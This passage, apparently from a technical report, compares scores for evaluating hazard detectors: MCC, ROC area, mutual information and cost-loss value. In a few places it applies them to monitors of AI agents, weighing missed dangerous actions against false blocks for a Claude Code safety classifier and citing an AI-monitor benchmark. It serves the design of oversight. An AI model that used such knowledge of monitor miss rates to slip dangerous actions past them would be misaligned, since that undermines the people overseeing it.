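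The normalised information transfer factor comes from Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*. They start from perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy and can be read as the effective number of equally likely possibilities. A classifier reduces that number, and the factor is the size of the reduction divided by the number of classes k:

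factor = 2^(mutual information) / k

They tested it on a contest in which ten teams had to work out from brain recordings which of five kinds of video a person was watching. The fourth-placed entry, with an accuracy of 62%, cut the effective number of possibilities from 4.95 to 2.43, while the winner, at 68%, cut it only to 2.56. They attribute this to the winner confusing short clips with long films, while the other entry mostly made mistakes within each group. This distinction is useful for a detector with several kinds of alert.

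When a detector can only alert or stay silent and cases are evenly split, the factor runs from 0.5 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. The range is much narrower when hazards are rare. The running example's detector gets 0.502, and a perfect detector at the same base rate would get 0.504. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno advise data set builders to keep the classes balanced, which helps in a contest but not on a real network. At any given base rate, the factor ranks detectors exactly as the uncertainty coefficient does, so an overseer can use whichever is easier to read without changing the ranking.

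### Confusion entropy and the Matthews coefficient

Confusion entropy (CEN) depends mainly on the number and spread of the errors, and less strongly on how the correct cases divide between the classes. Lower is better and 0 is perfect. Delgado and Núñez-González (2019), in *Enhancing Confusion Entropy (CEN) for binary and multiclass classification*, give a formula for two classes. With m, q, h and c as the shares of misses, false alarms, hits and correct silences, it is

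CEN = ½(m + q) × log₂(1 − (h − c)²) − m log₂ m − q log₂ q

Confusion entropy is 0.040 for the running example's detector and 0.0055 for a detector that never fires. Lower is better, so confusion entropy, like accuracy, wrongly ranks the silent detector higher.

Jurman, Riccadonna and Furlanello (2012), in *A Comparison of MCC and CEN Error Measures in Multi-Class Prediction*, recommend MCC as the general-purpose choice and advise against using confusion entropy for two classes. In 200,000 random confusion matrices with 3 to 30 classes, confusion entropy and a logarithmic function of MCC had a correlation of 0.994, close enough that either would usually do. Across all 4.6 million possible two-class matrices with up to 100 cases, the two scores were only weakly related. For two classes, confusion entropy can exceed 1, its supposed maximum. It also has no fixed value for random guessing, whereas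 MCC is always 0.

Delgado and Núñez-González show that confusion entropy behaves oddly with two classes. In their example of 12 cases split evenly between the classes, the score goes 0, 0.60, 0.86, 1.00, 1.06, 1.05, 1.00 as the number of errors rises from none to all 12 in steps of two, so a coin toss and a detector that is wrong every time get the same score. Their modified version, which stops counting correct cases twice, rises steadily. But it still gives a better score to the detector that never fires (0.007) than to the running example's detector (0.046).

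Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno disagree with the recommendation to use MCC. They found that it ranks classifiers much as accuracy does. However, the classes in their brain-recording task were almost perfectly balanced, and most scores agree with accuracy on balanced data. The two scores differ when hazards are rare: if 0.1% of cases are hazards, a detector that never gives a warning has an accuracy of 99.9%, but its MCC is undefined or, by convention, 0.

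### Two detectors at two base rates

Comparing the running example's detector with a stricter one that catches 70% of hazards and flags only 0.1% of harmless cases shows how much the choice of score matters.

| Score | Running example, 1 in 1,000 | Stricter, 1 in 1,000 | Running example, 1 in 10 | Stricter, 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.850 | 0.945 | 0.850 |
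| Product of the two rates | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| MCC | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Uncertainty coefficient | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Mutual information / joint entropy | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Information transfer factor | 0.5019 | 0.5020 | 0.636 | 0.603 |
| Confusion entropy (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0.114 | 0.135 |

The running example's detector does better on the first three scores at both base rates. On every other score, the stricter detector does better when 1 case in 1,000 is hazardous, and the running example's detector does better when 1 in 10 is.

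The counts explain the switch. In 100,000 cases at the lower base rate, the running example's detector finds 20 more hazards than the stricter one and raises about 900 more false alarms. At the higher base rate, it finds 2,000 more hazards for 810 more false alarms. Most overseers would much prefer the second trade, so a score that does not distinguish the two situations is a poor guide to buying a detector for either.

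The scores that do change can still rank detectors differently. If the stricter detector caught only 60% of hazards, it would still have a higher F1 (0.46 against 0.15) and MCC (0.47 against 0.27) at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but its uncertainty coefficient would drop to 0.42, below the running example's 0.48. F1 and MCC penalize false alarms more heavily, although false alarms lose few bits for an overseer who knows the base rate. These scores don't show whether real overseers discount alerts by the base rate.

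*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) treats this sensitivity as a defect. For one of its models, the threshold that maximises F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as the base rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, and the threshold that maximises MCC rose almost identically. The best threshold should rise somewhat when hazards become rarer and the consequences of errors stay the same, because a given score is then weaker evidence of a hazard. But at 0.99 a detector may hardly ever fire, and F1 and MCC can't show whether that is acceptable because neither accounts for the consequences of errors.

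### ROC curves and the area under them

The scores so far describe a detector at one threshold, whereas a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where nothing raises an alert, to the top right, where everything does. A useless detector follows the diagonal, and J at each threshold is the vertical distance from the diagonal to the curve.

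The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random hazardous case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on the base rate. Baygin and colleagues simulated a detector whose scores for hazardous and harmless cases follow bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart. Its area was 0.866 whether 50% or 1% of the cases were hazardous. Average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, fell from 0.88 at the 50% base rate to 0.35 at 1%.

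*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues for the area because of that stability. But the area is the mean detection rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. An overseer of rare hazards may be able to tolerate a false positive rate of at most 1%, in which case 99% of the weight falls on thresholds they would not use. With 100,000 cases, 100 of them hazards, half the weight falls on thresholds that would produce more than 49,950 false alarms.

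The area under the curve can favor the detector that catches fewer hazards at the false positive rate people would use. Take a detector that catches 60% of hazards at a false positive rate of 0.1% and ranks the remaining cases at random. Its area is 0.80. The bell-curve detector has a larger area (0.86 without sampling noise) but catches only 6% of hazards at that false positive rate. It catches more hazards than the first detector only above a false positive rate of about 13.5%, which would mean some 13,500 false alarms for 100 hazards. Gu and colleagues object to the area for the same reason, and argue that when curves cross, each detector should be judged at its best setting, since that is how people run it.

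*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) goes further and calls the area under the ROC curve incoherent. It objects that the area averages over thresholds using weights that depend on the detector's own scores. Two detectors can therefore be judged under different assumptions about how bad misses and false alarms are, although that depends on the overseer's problem, not the detector.

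*Towards ROC Curves in Cost Space* (2011) offers a defence. Suppose the user sets the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of all cases, and that this share rises in step with the relative cost of a miss, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The average cost is then

2b(1 − b)(1 − area) + 1/3 − b(1 − b)

and falls in a straight line as the area rises. So the area has a consistent meaning after all, but not one that helps with rare hazards. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a useless detector has an average cost of 0.3333 and a perfect one 0.3323. The rule flags half of all cases on average, nearly all of them harmless, and no detector can do much about that.

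In 2012, Jurman and colleagues considered the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) the more natural choice wherever a detector produces scores, but Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue the opposite in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*.

### Mutual information along the curve

Each point on a ROC curve is a pair of error rates, which together with a base rate are enough to calculate mutual information. Hughes, Kopetzky and McRoberts (2020), in *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors*, plot this value against the threshold. They work on crop disease, where decisions rely on a risk score during the season because the diagnosis comes too late to act on. Using four simulated pairs of score distributions and nine base rates from 10% to 90%, they found that mutual information always had a single peak, which moved slowly to lower thresholds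 as the base rate rose.

Hughes and colleagues' main result concerns a second curve, which plots precision against the share of silences in which a hazard was present. Growers and doctors care about these quantities, but the curve has awkward shapes and changes with the base rate. Choosing a threshold from each curve separately can give two different thresholds. In one of their examples, J peaks at a threshold of 1.5 and its counterpart on the second curve peaks at 2.0. Mutual information is the same at a given threshold on both curves, so its peak gives a single threshold. They present this peak as guidance and suggest checking the ordinary rates around it.

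The method separates the two detectors whose areas were misleading. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the bell-curve detector's uncertainty coefficient is at most about 0.09 at any threshold, while the other detector's reaches 0.42.

Fabris's global information ratio summarizes how informative a graded score is in one number. It extends the information ratio, which averages over base rates, from a single alert to all levels of the score. In a trial of 42,760 women, it was 0.200 for film mammograms and 0.229 for digital ones. It can also pick up signals that the ROC area misses. If both very high and very low blood pressure indicate illness, ranking patients from low to high puts the ill at both ends, and the ROC area can be 0.5, the same as guessing. In one such case the global information ratio was 0.34. Its weakness, like that of every average over base rates, is that it gives most weight to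 base rates at which hazards are common.

### Matching the score to the purpose

The uncertainty coefficient is the best score for an overseer who roughly knows the base rate and wants to compare detectors. MCC is more familiar and is a fair substitute if the test set has a realistic base rate or the evaluator recalculates the score for one.

A developer who doesn't know where the detector will run should publish the detection rate and the false positive rate at each usable threshold, because a buyer can compute the other scores from them. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, takes this approach and calculates precision for a stated base rate. J and balanced accuracy are acceptable summaries of the two rates, but buyers should not base a purchase on them when hazards are rare. The ROC area is useful early in development, before anyone has chosen a threshold, for checking whether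 the scores carry any signal.

F1 is suitable when true negatives can't be counted, but even then, reporting precision and the detection rate separately is more informative. The information transfer factor and the multiclass version of MCC both work when there are several kinds of hazard. Confusion entropy isn't useful for alerts that are only on or off.

When someone can estimate, even roughly, how much harm a miss and a false alarm each cause, expected cost is a better measure than any of these scores because it can use those estimates directly. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends it over MCC for judging a classifier's decisions.

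## Unequal costs of misses and false alarms

Expected cost weighs a detector's errors by the harm they do. Meteorologists have long used it because many people rely on the same forecast but would lose different amounts if it were wrong. Their standard tool, the cost-loss model, dates back to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström and applies to any alert where the overseer either acts or does nothing.

### The cost-loss model

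Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, starts with a user who can pay a cost C for protection against a hazard that would otherwise cause a loss L. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer acts | C | C |
| Overseer does nothing | L | 0 |

Acting always costs C, while doing nothing costs L with probability p, or pL on average. So the overseer should act when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. If an uncaught intrusion costs 50 times as much as an investigation, investigating makes sense whenever the chance of an intrusion exceeds 2%.

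The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and it can be calculated from the cost-loss ratio. A false alarm wastes C. A miss costs L, but the overseer would have paid C even with perfect warning, so the avoidable part is L − C. The cost ratio is therefore (L − C)/C, or L/C − 1, which is 49 in the intrusion example. If acting prevents only part of the damage, L is the part it prevents.

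Without a detector, the overseer's best policy is to act in every case or in none, whichever is cheaper. With base rate b, this costs C or bL per case. A perfect detector would cost bC. Richardson defines the relative value V of a detector as the saving it brings, as a share of the saving from a perfect one. Write α for C/L, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Then

V = [min(α, b) − f × α(1 − b) + d × b(1 − α) − b] / [min(α, b) − bα]

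A perfect detector has a value of 1. A value of 0 means the overseer does no better by following the detector than by ignoring it, and a negative value means they do worse.

### The value curve of the running example

In 100,000 cases, the running example's detector raises 1,089 alerts and misses 10 hazards. An overseer who acts on every alert and on nothing else incurs a total cost of 1,089C + 10L. The table gives the totals in units of C.

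| L/C | Cost without a detector | Cost when following the alerts | Cost with a perfect detector | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 (never act) | 1,189 | 100 | −0.21 |
| 20 | 2,000 (never act) | 1,289 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 10,000 (never act) | 2,089 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 (either policy) | 11,089 | 100 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 (always act) | 51,089 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 20,000 | 100,000 (always act) | 201,089 | 100 | −1.01 |

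The curve rises from zero at an L/C of 12.1, peaks at 1,000 and falls back to zero at 9,891. Outside that range the alert has no value, because it never changes what a sensible overseer does. When L is only 10 times C, a flagged case's 8.3% chance of a hazard is too low to justify acting, and when L is 20,000 times C, even an unflagged case's chance of about 1 in 9,900 is high enough to justify it.

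As a cost ratio, the range runs from 11.1, the number of false alarms per hit (999/90), to 9,890, the number of correct silences per miss (98,901/10). Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would reduce the lower limit to 1.1, and cutting the miss rate tenfold would raise the upper limit to about 98,900. So the common advice to concentrate on false positives suits overseers whose misses do fairly little harm, but an overseer facing a catastrophe gains more from fewer misses.

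Richardson shows that the peak always comes where C/L equals the base rate, and that its height is d − f, which is Youden's J. J therefore measures the detector's value to the overseer who benefits most from it, and can greatly overstate its value to everyone else. Richardson's example is a single five-day forecast of more than 1 mm of rain from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Users with a C/L near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none.

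Most real users seem to have low cost-loss ratios. The studies Richardson collects found ratios of 0.03 for raisin growers protecting drying fruit, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for winter road gritting. These correspond to cost ratios between 7 and 99.

A forecast that gives probabilities serves more users than a yes-or-no forecast, because each user can act at their own threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) measured this for an AI model's one-day forecasts of unusual warmth. The single forecast had value for cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, while a set of varied forecasts, which yields probabilities, had value from 0.01 to 0.71. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), AI models struggled to provide value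 for rain and wind at ratios below 0.01, where users have the most to lose relative to the cost of acting. The range can also shrink for rarer events. In *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), a basic model of magnetic disturbances near the poles was useful to fewer users as the disturbances became more extreme.

### The cost ratio that mutual information assumes

Mutual information has no input for costs, but it still trades misses against false alarms at a definite rate. The slopes of the formula give that rate. Let I be the mutual information. If the detection rate d rises slightly while f stays the same, I changes at the rate

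∂I/∂d = b × log[P(hazard | alert) / P(hazard | silence)]

If f rises slightly while d stays the same, I changes at the rate

∂I/∂f = −(1 − b) × log[P(no hazard | silence) / P(no hazard | alert)]

Now let M be the cost of a miss and Q the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of errors per case is M × b(1 − d) + Q × (1 − b)f. Its slopes are −Mb for the detection rate and Q(1 − b) for the false positive rate. Mutual information and expected cost agree on which small changes are improvements when their slopes are in the same proportion. The factors b and 1 − b cancel, which leaves

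M/Q = log[P(hazard | alert) / P(hazard | silence)] / log[P(no hazard | silence) / P(no hazard | alert)]

In the running example, a hazard is 817 times as likely after an alert as after a silence, and the absence of a hazard is 1.09 times as likely after a silence as after an alert. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 9.68 and 0.124 bits. These are also the changes in a case's contribution to mutual information when its outcome improves. Turning a miss (−3.31 bits) into a hit (+6.37 bits) gains 9.68 bits, and turning a false alarm into a correct silence gains 0.124 bits. Near the current alert setting, mutual information therefore weights a miss 78 times as heavily as a false alarm, so one more hit offsets up to about 78 more false alarms.

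Other scores have their own rates. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that accuracy amounts to a cost ratio of 1. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that J sets the ratio to the number of harmless cases per hazardous one. The same calculation for F1 gives 2/F1 − 1. For the running example's error rates, the implied cost ratios are:

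| Score | Base rate 1 in 10 | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 1.2 | 12 | 1,100 |
| Mutual information | 1.8 | 78 | 7,600 |
| Youden's J | 9 | 999 | 99,999 |

Every score except accuracy gives a miss more weight when hazards are rarer. Few overseers would agree with this weighting. Smits finds it hard to imagine that a cancer specialist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men.

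The implied ratio also depends on the detector. For the stricter detector that catches 70% of hazards and flags 0.1% of harmless cases, mutual information implies a ratio of 14 at the base rate of 1 in 1,000.

### How the true cost ratio moves the threshold

An overseer who can adjust the threshold has a choice of error rates along a ROC curve. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the cheapest point. Starting from a detector that never fires, lower the threshold and keep going while the extra hits are worth more than the extra false alarms. The expected cost is lowest where the slope of the curve, the gain in detection rate per unit of false positive rate, equals

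φ = [(1 − b) / b] / cost ratio

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a cost ratio of 10 gives a slope of about 100, so raising the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points is worthwhile only if the detection rate rises by at least 1 point. A cost ratio of 10,000 gives a slope of about 0.1, so raising the false positive rate by 1 point is worthwhile even if the detection rate rises by only 0.1 points.

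Stephenson works this out for curves on which the odds ratio θ, the odds of an alert in a hazardous case divided by the odds in a harmless one, is the same at every threshold. The best false positive rate is then (√(θ/φ) − 1)/(θ − 1). The running example's odds are 9 to 1 for hazardous cases and 1 to 99 for harmless ones, so θ is 891. If its curve has this shape, the best settings for 100,000 cases are:

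| Cost ratio | False positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22% | 67% | 223 | 33 |
| 56 | 0.68% | 86% | 684 | 14 |
| 110 | 1% | 90% | 999 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10.5% | 99.1% | 10,489 | 1 |

The third row is the running example's current setting, and the second has the highest mutual information. Choosing this detector's threshold by mutual information minimizes cost only for an overseer with a cost ratio of 56.

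The threshold that maximizes mutual information can cost much more than the best threshold. When a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, errors at the best threshold cost as much as 557 false alarms, compared with 824 at the mutual-information threshold, 1,099 at the present setting and 1,000 for never acting. When a miss costs 10,000 times as much, the best threshold costs about 20,000 and the mutual-information threshold about 141,000. Acting on every case costs 99,900, so the most informative threshold is then worse than having no detector. A different curve would change these figures, but the best threshold would still be lower when misses cost more relative to false alarms.

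These figures assume that the overseer knows the curve, but in practice people choose thresholds from past cases. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, distinguishes a forecast's potential value, when each user has the best threshold, from its actual value on new cases. The actual value can be lower if conditions change or if the past sample was small. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates an AI system that forecasts heavy rain up to six hours ahead, reports the highest value that any threshold achieves at each cost-loss ratio, so its results are potential values.

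### The objection that costs are subjective

Gu and colleagues kept cost estimates out of C_ID in reaction to a method by Gaffney and Ulvila that combines ROC curves with cost analysis and picks the point with the lowest expected cost. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) later set out the method at length. Gu and colleagues object that security teams lack good risk models, so the cost of a missed attack is largely a guess. They add that the ratio between the costs of misses and false alarms need not be constant, because another false alarm may cost more when analysts already have too many.

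They also find that the expected cost can be insensitive to a detector's error rates. In their example, the base rate is 1 in 100,000, the false positive rate is 0.1% and the miss rate is 10%. If the cost ratio is below about 111, small changes in the error rates don't change the expected cost, and the same is true when the ratio is very high. The formula puts the upper limit at about a million, not the 100,000 they give, which leaves out the miss rate. In the cost-loss model this insensitivity is correct, because the alert is worth nothing to the overseer at these ratios, though they present it as a defect of the method. C_ID gives a detector the same score whether or not the cost ratio is in the range where its alerts are useful.

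Difficulty estimating costs was also the original reason for using information measures in medicine. According to Casagrande and colleagues, Good and Card suggested in 1971 that doctors could use mutual information as a "quasi-utility", a stand-in for the real benefits and harms of a diagnosis.

Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, argues on similar grounds that mutual information balances the errors objectively when nobody has supplied costs. Hu compares classifiers that minimise expected cost with classifiers that maximise mutual information, using simulated scores with bell-shaped distributions. In one test, the two groups' averages are two standard deviations apart and one group becomes steadily rarer. When both errors cost the same, the cost-based classifier misses 16% of that group when it makes up half of the cases,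 54% when it makes up a tenth and 99% when it makes up a thousandth. The mutual-information classifier misses 16%, 26% and 34%, and its miss rate levels off at about 35%.

The cost-based classifier fails here because equal costs are a bad assumption for rare hazards, so comparing it with the classifier that maximises mutual information amounts to comparing two cost ratios. This follows from Hu's own method, which gives, for any threshold, the cost ratio at which a cost-based classifier would choose that threshold. In an example with two equally common groups, one with scores spread twice as widely as the other, maximising mutual information is equivalent to treating errors on the narrower group as 2.002 times as costly. Applied to the test with the rare group, the same formula gives implied cost ratios of 1, 4 and about 300 when that group's share is a half, a tenth and a thousandth.

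Choosing the threshold that maximizes mutual information therefore implies a cost ratio that nobody chose. Smits makes the general point that any cut-off is optimal for some cost ratio, whether or not the person who set it had one in mind. Because the ratio is never stated, an overseer who uses the most informative threshold has no chance to notice if it is absurd. Gu and colleagues are right that cost estimates are uncertain, but that is a reason to try several values.

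Gu and colleagues suggest adding cost weights to C_ID when a good risk model is available. They would weight misses heavily for a military network, for example, or false alarms for a single overloaded operator. As printed, their formula divides by the sum of the four weights, so with equal weights a useless detector scores 0.75 instead of 0. *Blockchain Large Language Models* (2023), which describes a detector for attacks on cryptocurrency transactions, uses another cost-aware version of C_ID. It counts the time an operator spends inspecting a transaction as the cost of an alert and assumes that stopping an attack adds no further cost. Once someone has estimated those costs, expected cost is simpler and easier to interpret than a cost-aware C_ID.

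### How precisely the ratio must be known

A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often enough to choose between detectors. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the running example's detector raises about 45 more false alarms than the stricter one for each extra hazard it finds, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 45 times as bad as a false alarm. An overseer who believes the ratio is in the hundreds can choose it without knowing whether the ratio is 200 or 800.

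The same calculation applies to the two versions of the Claude Code classifier. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 100,000 actions the quick pass alone makes about 8,490 false blocks and 6.6 misses, while the full pipeline makes about 400 false blocks and 17 misses. The quick pass is better only if a missed dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as an unnecessary block. That threshold is as uncertain as the miss rates, but someone running the agent on disposable test files and someone running it on a live customer database could easily be on opposite sides of it.

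Richardson describes a way to get a ratio from people who cannot put a price on the outcomes. The best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The overseer then chooses between paying for certain protection and taking a gamble that ends in the worst outcome with some probability. The probability at which the overseer has no preference is their threshold for acting, and it replaces C/L in all the formulas. People who dread the worst outcome will act at lower probabilities than their average losses would justify.

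An evaluator who cannot estimate even a rough cost ratio can average over many. Flores and colleagues explain that log loss, a common score for probability forecasts, is the average cost of errors over all cost ratios, with the costs of a miss and a false alarm scaled to add up to 1. The average gives equal weight to equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 10 to 100 counts as much as the range from 100 to 1,000. The proof also works for mutual information. If the overseer knows the probability of a hazard after an alert and after a silence and acts accordingly, the mutual information is the detector's total saving over all cost ratios on that logarithmic scale. The total is in natural units, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. For the running example, the saving is zero outside the range from 11.1 to 9,890, and the total inside it is 0.0038 natural units, or 0.0055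 bits, as before. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the general rules for converting weights over cost ratios into measures of information.

The best defence of mutual information as a general-purpose score is that it is the average benefit to an overseer about whom an evaluator knows nothing. But evaluators usually know something about the overseer. Assel and colleagues, whom Flores and colleagues cite, criticised such averages in medicine because they include cost ratios that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range. For an overseer whose cost ratio is between 20 and 500, their bounded version of the average saving is about 10% larger for the running example's detector than for the stricter one, although the stricter detector has the higher uncertainty coefficient. An evaluator can skip the averaging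 only if one detector is at least as good as the other at every cost ratio, the case Blackwell's theorem describes.

### Rare disasters and the spread of losses

Expected cost is an average over many cases, so when hazards are rare, it can poorly describe what any one overseer experiences. Stephenson instead looks at the whole distribution of losses. Suppose each day has a 1 in 30 chance of a harmful event, such as freezing temperatures. Protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and someone follows the warnings for a 30-day month. The forecasts' ROC curve has an odds ratio of 10, so they are far weaker than the running example's detector.

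The expected loss falls steadily as the detection rate rises and climbs steadily as the false positive rate rises. More false alarms can still make losses more predictable by reducing the variance, which measures how much the total loss differs from month to month. Even a perfect forecast leaves some variance because the number of freezing days changes from one month to the next. Acting every day brings the variance to zero because the cost is then the same every month.

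To balance misses and false alarms, Stephenson uses Value-at-Risk, the loss exceeded in only 1% of months, and simulates 1,000 months at each of 100 points on the curve. The expected loss is lowest at a false positive rate of about 8%, and the Value-at-Risk is lowest at about 23%. Moving from the first setting to the second raises the detection rate from a little under 50% to 75%, and the number of warnings from about three to seven a month. The second setting leads to fewer very bad months, but its expected loss is about a fifth higher, almost as high as if the user never acted.

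The effect is stronger for rarer hazards. With the running example's curve, a loss 1,000 times the cost of acting, and batches of 1,000 cases that contain one hazard on average, the threshold with the lowest expected cost has a false positive rate of 3.2%. The average cost per batch is then 66 times the cost of acting, but about 3% of batches include a miss and cost more than 1,000. Raising the false positive rate to 10.5% increases the average to 115, but the share of batches with a miss drops just below 1%, so the Value-at-Risk falls from over 1,000 to about 140. An organisation that could not survive a single miss might well accept the extra 49 per batch, but one that handles thousands of batches and can absorb the losses should not.

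Stephenson also considers vanishingly rare events. A warning system beats a policy of never acting only if its number of alerts per hazard is smaller than its detection rate times L/C. For the running example, with about 11 alerts per hazard, this again requires an L/C above 12.1. Forecasts of extreme weather typically detect a smaller share of events as the events become more extreme, and losses have some upper bound, so the permitted number of alerts per hazard shrinks towards zero. A warning system for such events can then beat never acting on average only if it issues far fewer warnings than there are events. That conclusion depends on the falling detection rate and would not apply to a detector that keeps catching most of the rarest hazards. Stephenson finds that the best system for an overseer who cares most about the worst outcomes warns more often, at a rate closer to that of the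 events themselves.

The calculation assumes that cases are independent. Heat waves and cold spells last for days, and Stephenson notes that such clustering generally makes total losses vary even more. The same is likely when one intruder attacks many machines or copies of one AI system share a fault, because a detector that misses one such case will probably miss the others.

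## When the more informative alert leads to worse decisions

The detector with more mutual information can lead to worse decisions. Gu and colleagues compare two detectors at a base rate of 1 intrusion in 100,000 cases. The thorough detector misses 1% of intrusions and flags 0.2% of harmless cases. The quiet detector misses 30% of intrusions but flags only 0.1% of harmless cases.

| Per million cases | Thorough detector | Quiet detector |
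|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9.9 | 7 |
| Misses | 0.1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.49% | 0.70% |
| C_ID | 0.487 | 0.337 |

The thorough detector has higher C_ID but lower precision than the quiet one. Gu and colleagues use the pair to argue for C_ID, which they call more precise and more sensitive than precision because it reflects the large difference in misses. But a score can be very sensitive to a difference that matters little to a particular overseer, so the choice between the detectors still depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

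### Who should use which detector

The table below gives the total loss from errors per million cases, counting one false alarm as one unit, for an overseer who acts on every alert and on nothing else.

| Cost ratio | Never act | Follow the thorough detector | Follow the quiet detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,010 | 1,300 |
| 180 | 1,800 | 2,018 | 1,540 |
| 250 | 2,500 | 2,025 | 1,750 |
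| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,100 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 301,000 |

If a miss is less than about 143 times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to ignore both detectors. The quiet detector is best at ratios from 143 to 345, and the thorough detector is best from 345 to about 10 million. Above that, it is better to act on every case.

An overseer with a cost ratio of 180 who picks the detector with the higher C_ID and follows its alerts ends up worse off than with no detector. The thorough detector raises 202 false alarms for each hit, so its alerts are worth acting on only at cost ratios above 202. The quiet detector raises 143 for each hit, so its alerts are worth acting on at a ratio of 180.

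Precision is the right guide for overseers near that lower limit, but it is misleading for everyone else. Gu and colleagues also compare C_ID with the share of silences that are correct. One of their two detectors flags 0.1% of harmless cases and misses 2% of intrusions, and the other flags 2% and misses 1%. The second detector's silences are more often correct, but the first has the higher C_ID, about 0.53 against 0.31 at these error rates. The second is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 190,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A security team could face a ratio that extreme if checking an alert costs a few dollars and a breach costs a few million.

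### Blackwell's theorem

Sometimes one detector is better than another no matter how much each kind of error matters. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1953 exactly when this happens, and Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) state his theorem in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. For any two signals about the same unknown condition, the first is at least as useful as the second to every decision maker, whatever their options and however they value the outcomes, if and only if the second is a noisy copy of the first. A noisy copy, or garbling, is a signal that someone could produce from the original by adding random errors, without looking at the condition again.

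Suppose the running example's detector sends its alerts through a pager that loses one in ten at random. An overseer with the pager gets a detection rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 0.9%. An overseer with the original alerts could reproduce this by ignoring a tenth of them at random, and could then make the same decisions with the same results, so nobody can be worse off with the original. This proves one half of the theorem. The other half, which is much harder to prove, states that if neither signal is a noisy copy of the other, each is strictly better for some decision maker.

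By the theorem, when detectors either alert or stay silent, one is at least as good as another for every overseer if its alerts are at least as likely to be true and its silences are at least as likely to be correct. A detector that does better on only one of these is better for some overseers and worse for others. This is the case for the quiet and thorough detectors. The quiet detector's alerts are more likely to be true (0.70% against 0.49%), but its silences are less likely to be correct. The chance of an intrusion after silence is about 1 in 333,000 for the quiet detector and 1 in 10 million for the thorough one.

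Most pairs that a buyer would seriously consider are like this, because designers usually trade one kind of error for the other. Lowering the threshold on a single detector makes the same kind of trade. If the ROC curve has the usual bowed shape, alerts become less reliable and silences more reliable, so no setting is best for everyone. But the detector's exact score is at least as informative as any alert made from it, since an alert is a garbled version of the score.

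The theorem covers a single decision maker who uses the signal as well as possible in a world that doesn't react. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, explain how the result can fail when other players adjust to what someone knows. In their example, two manufacturers choose how much to produce. If they choose at the same time, with equal costs and demand that falls linearly with price, they earn equal profits. If the second can see the first's choice, the first produces more because it knows the second will cut back in response. The second firm's profit falls by 44%, although the only change is that it has more information. An overseer who responds predictably to alerts could be exposed in a similar way, for instance if an intruder set off alerts on one machine to draw staff away from another.

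### Information that changes no decision

Blackwell's theorem implies that if one signal is at least as useful as another for every decision, it has at least as much mutual information. But a signal with more mutual information can still lead to worse decisions, because mutual information counts every change in the overseer's beliefs, while a decision changes only when a belief crosses the point at which acting becomes worthwhile.

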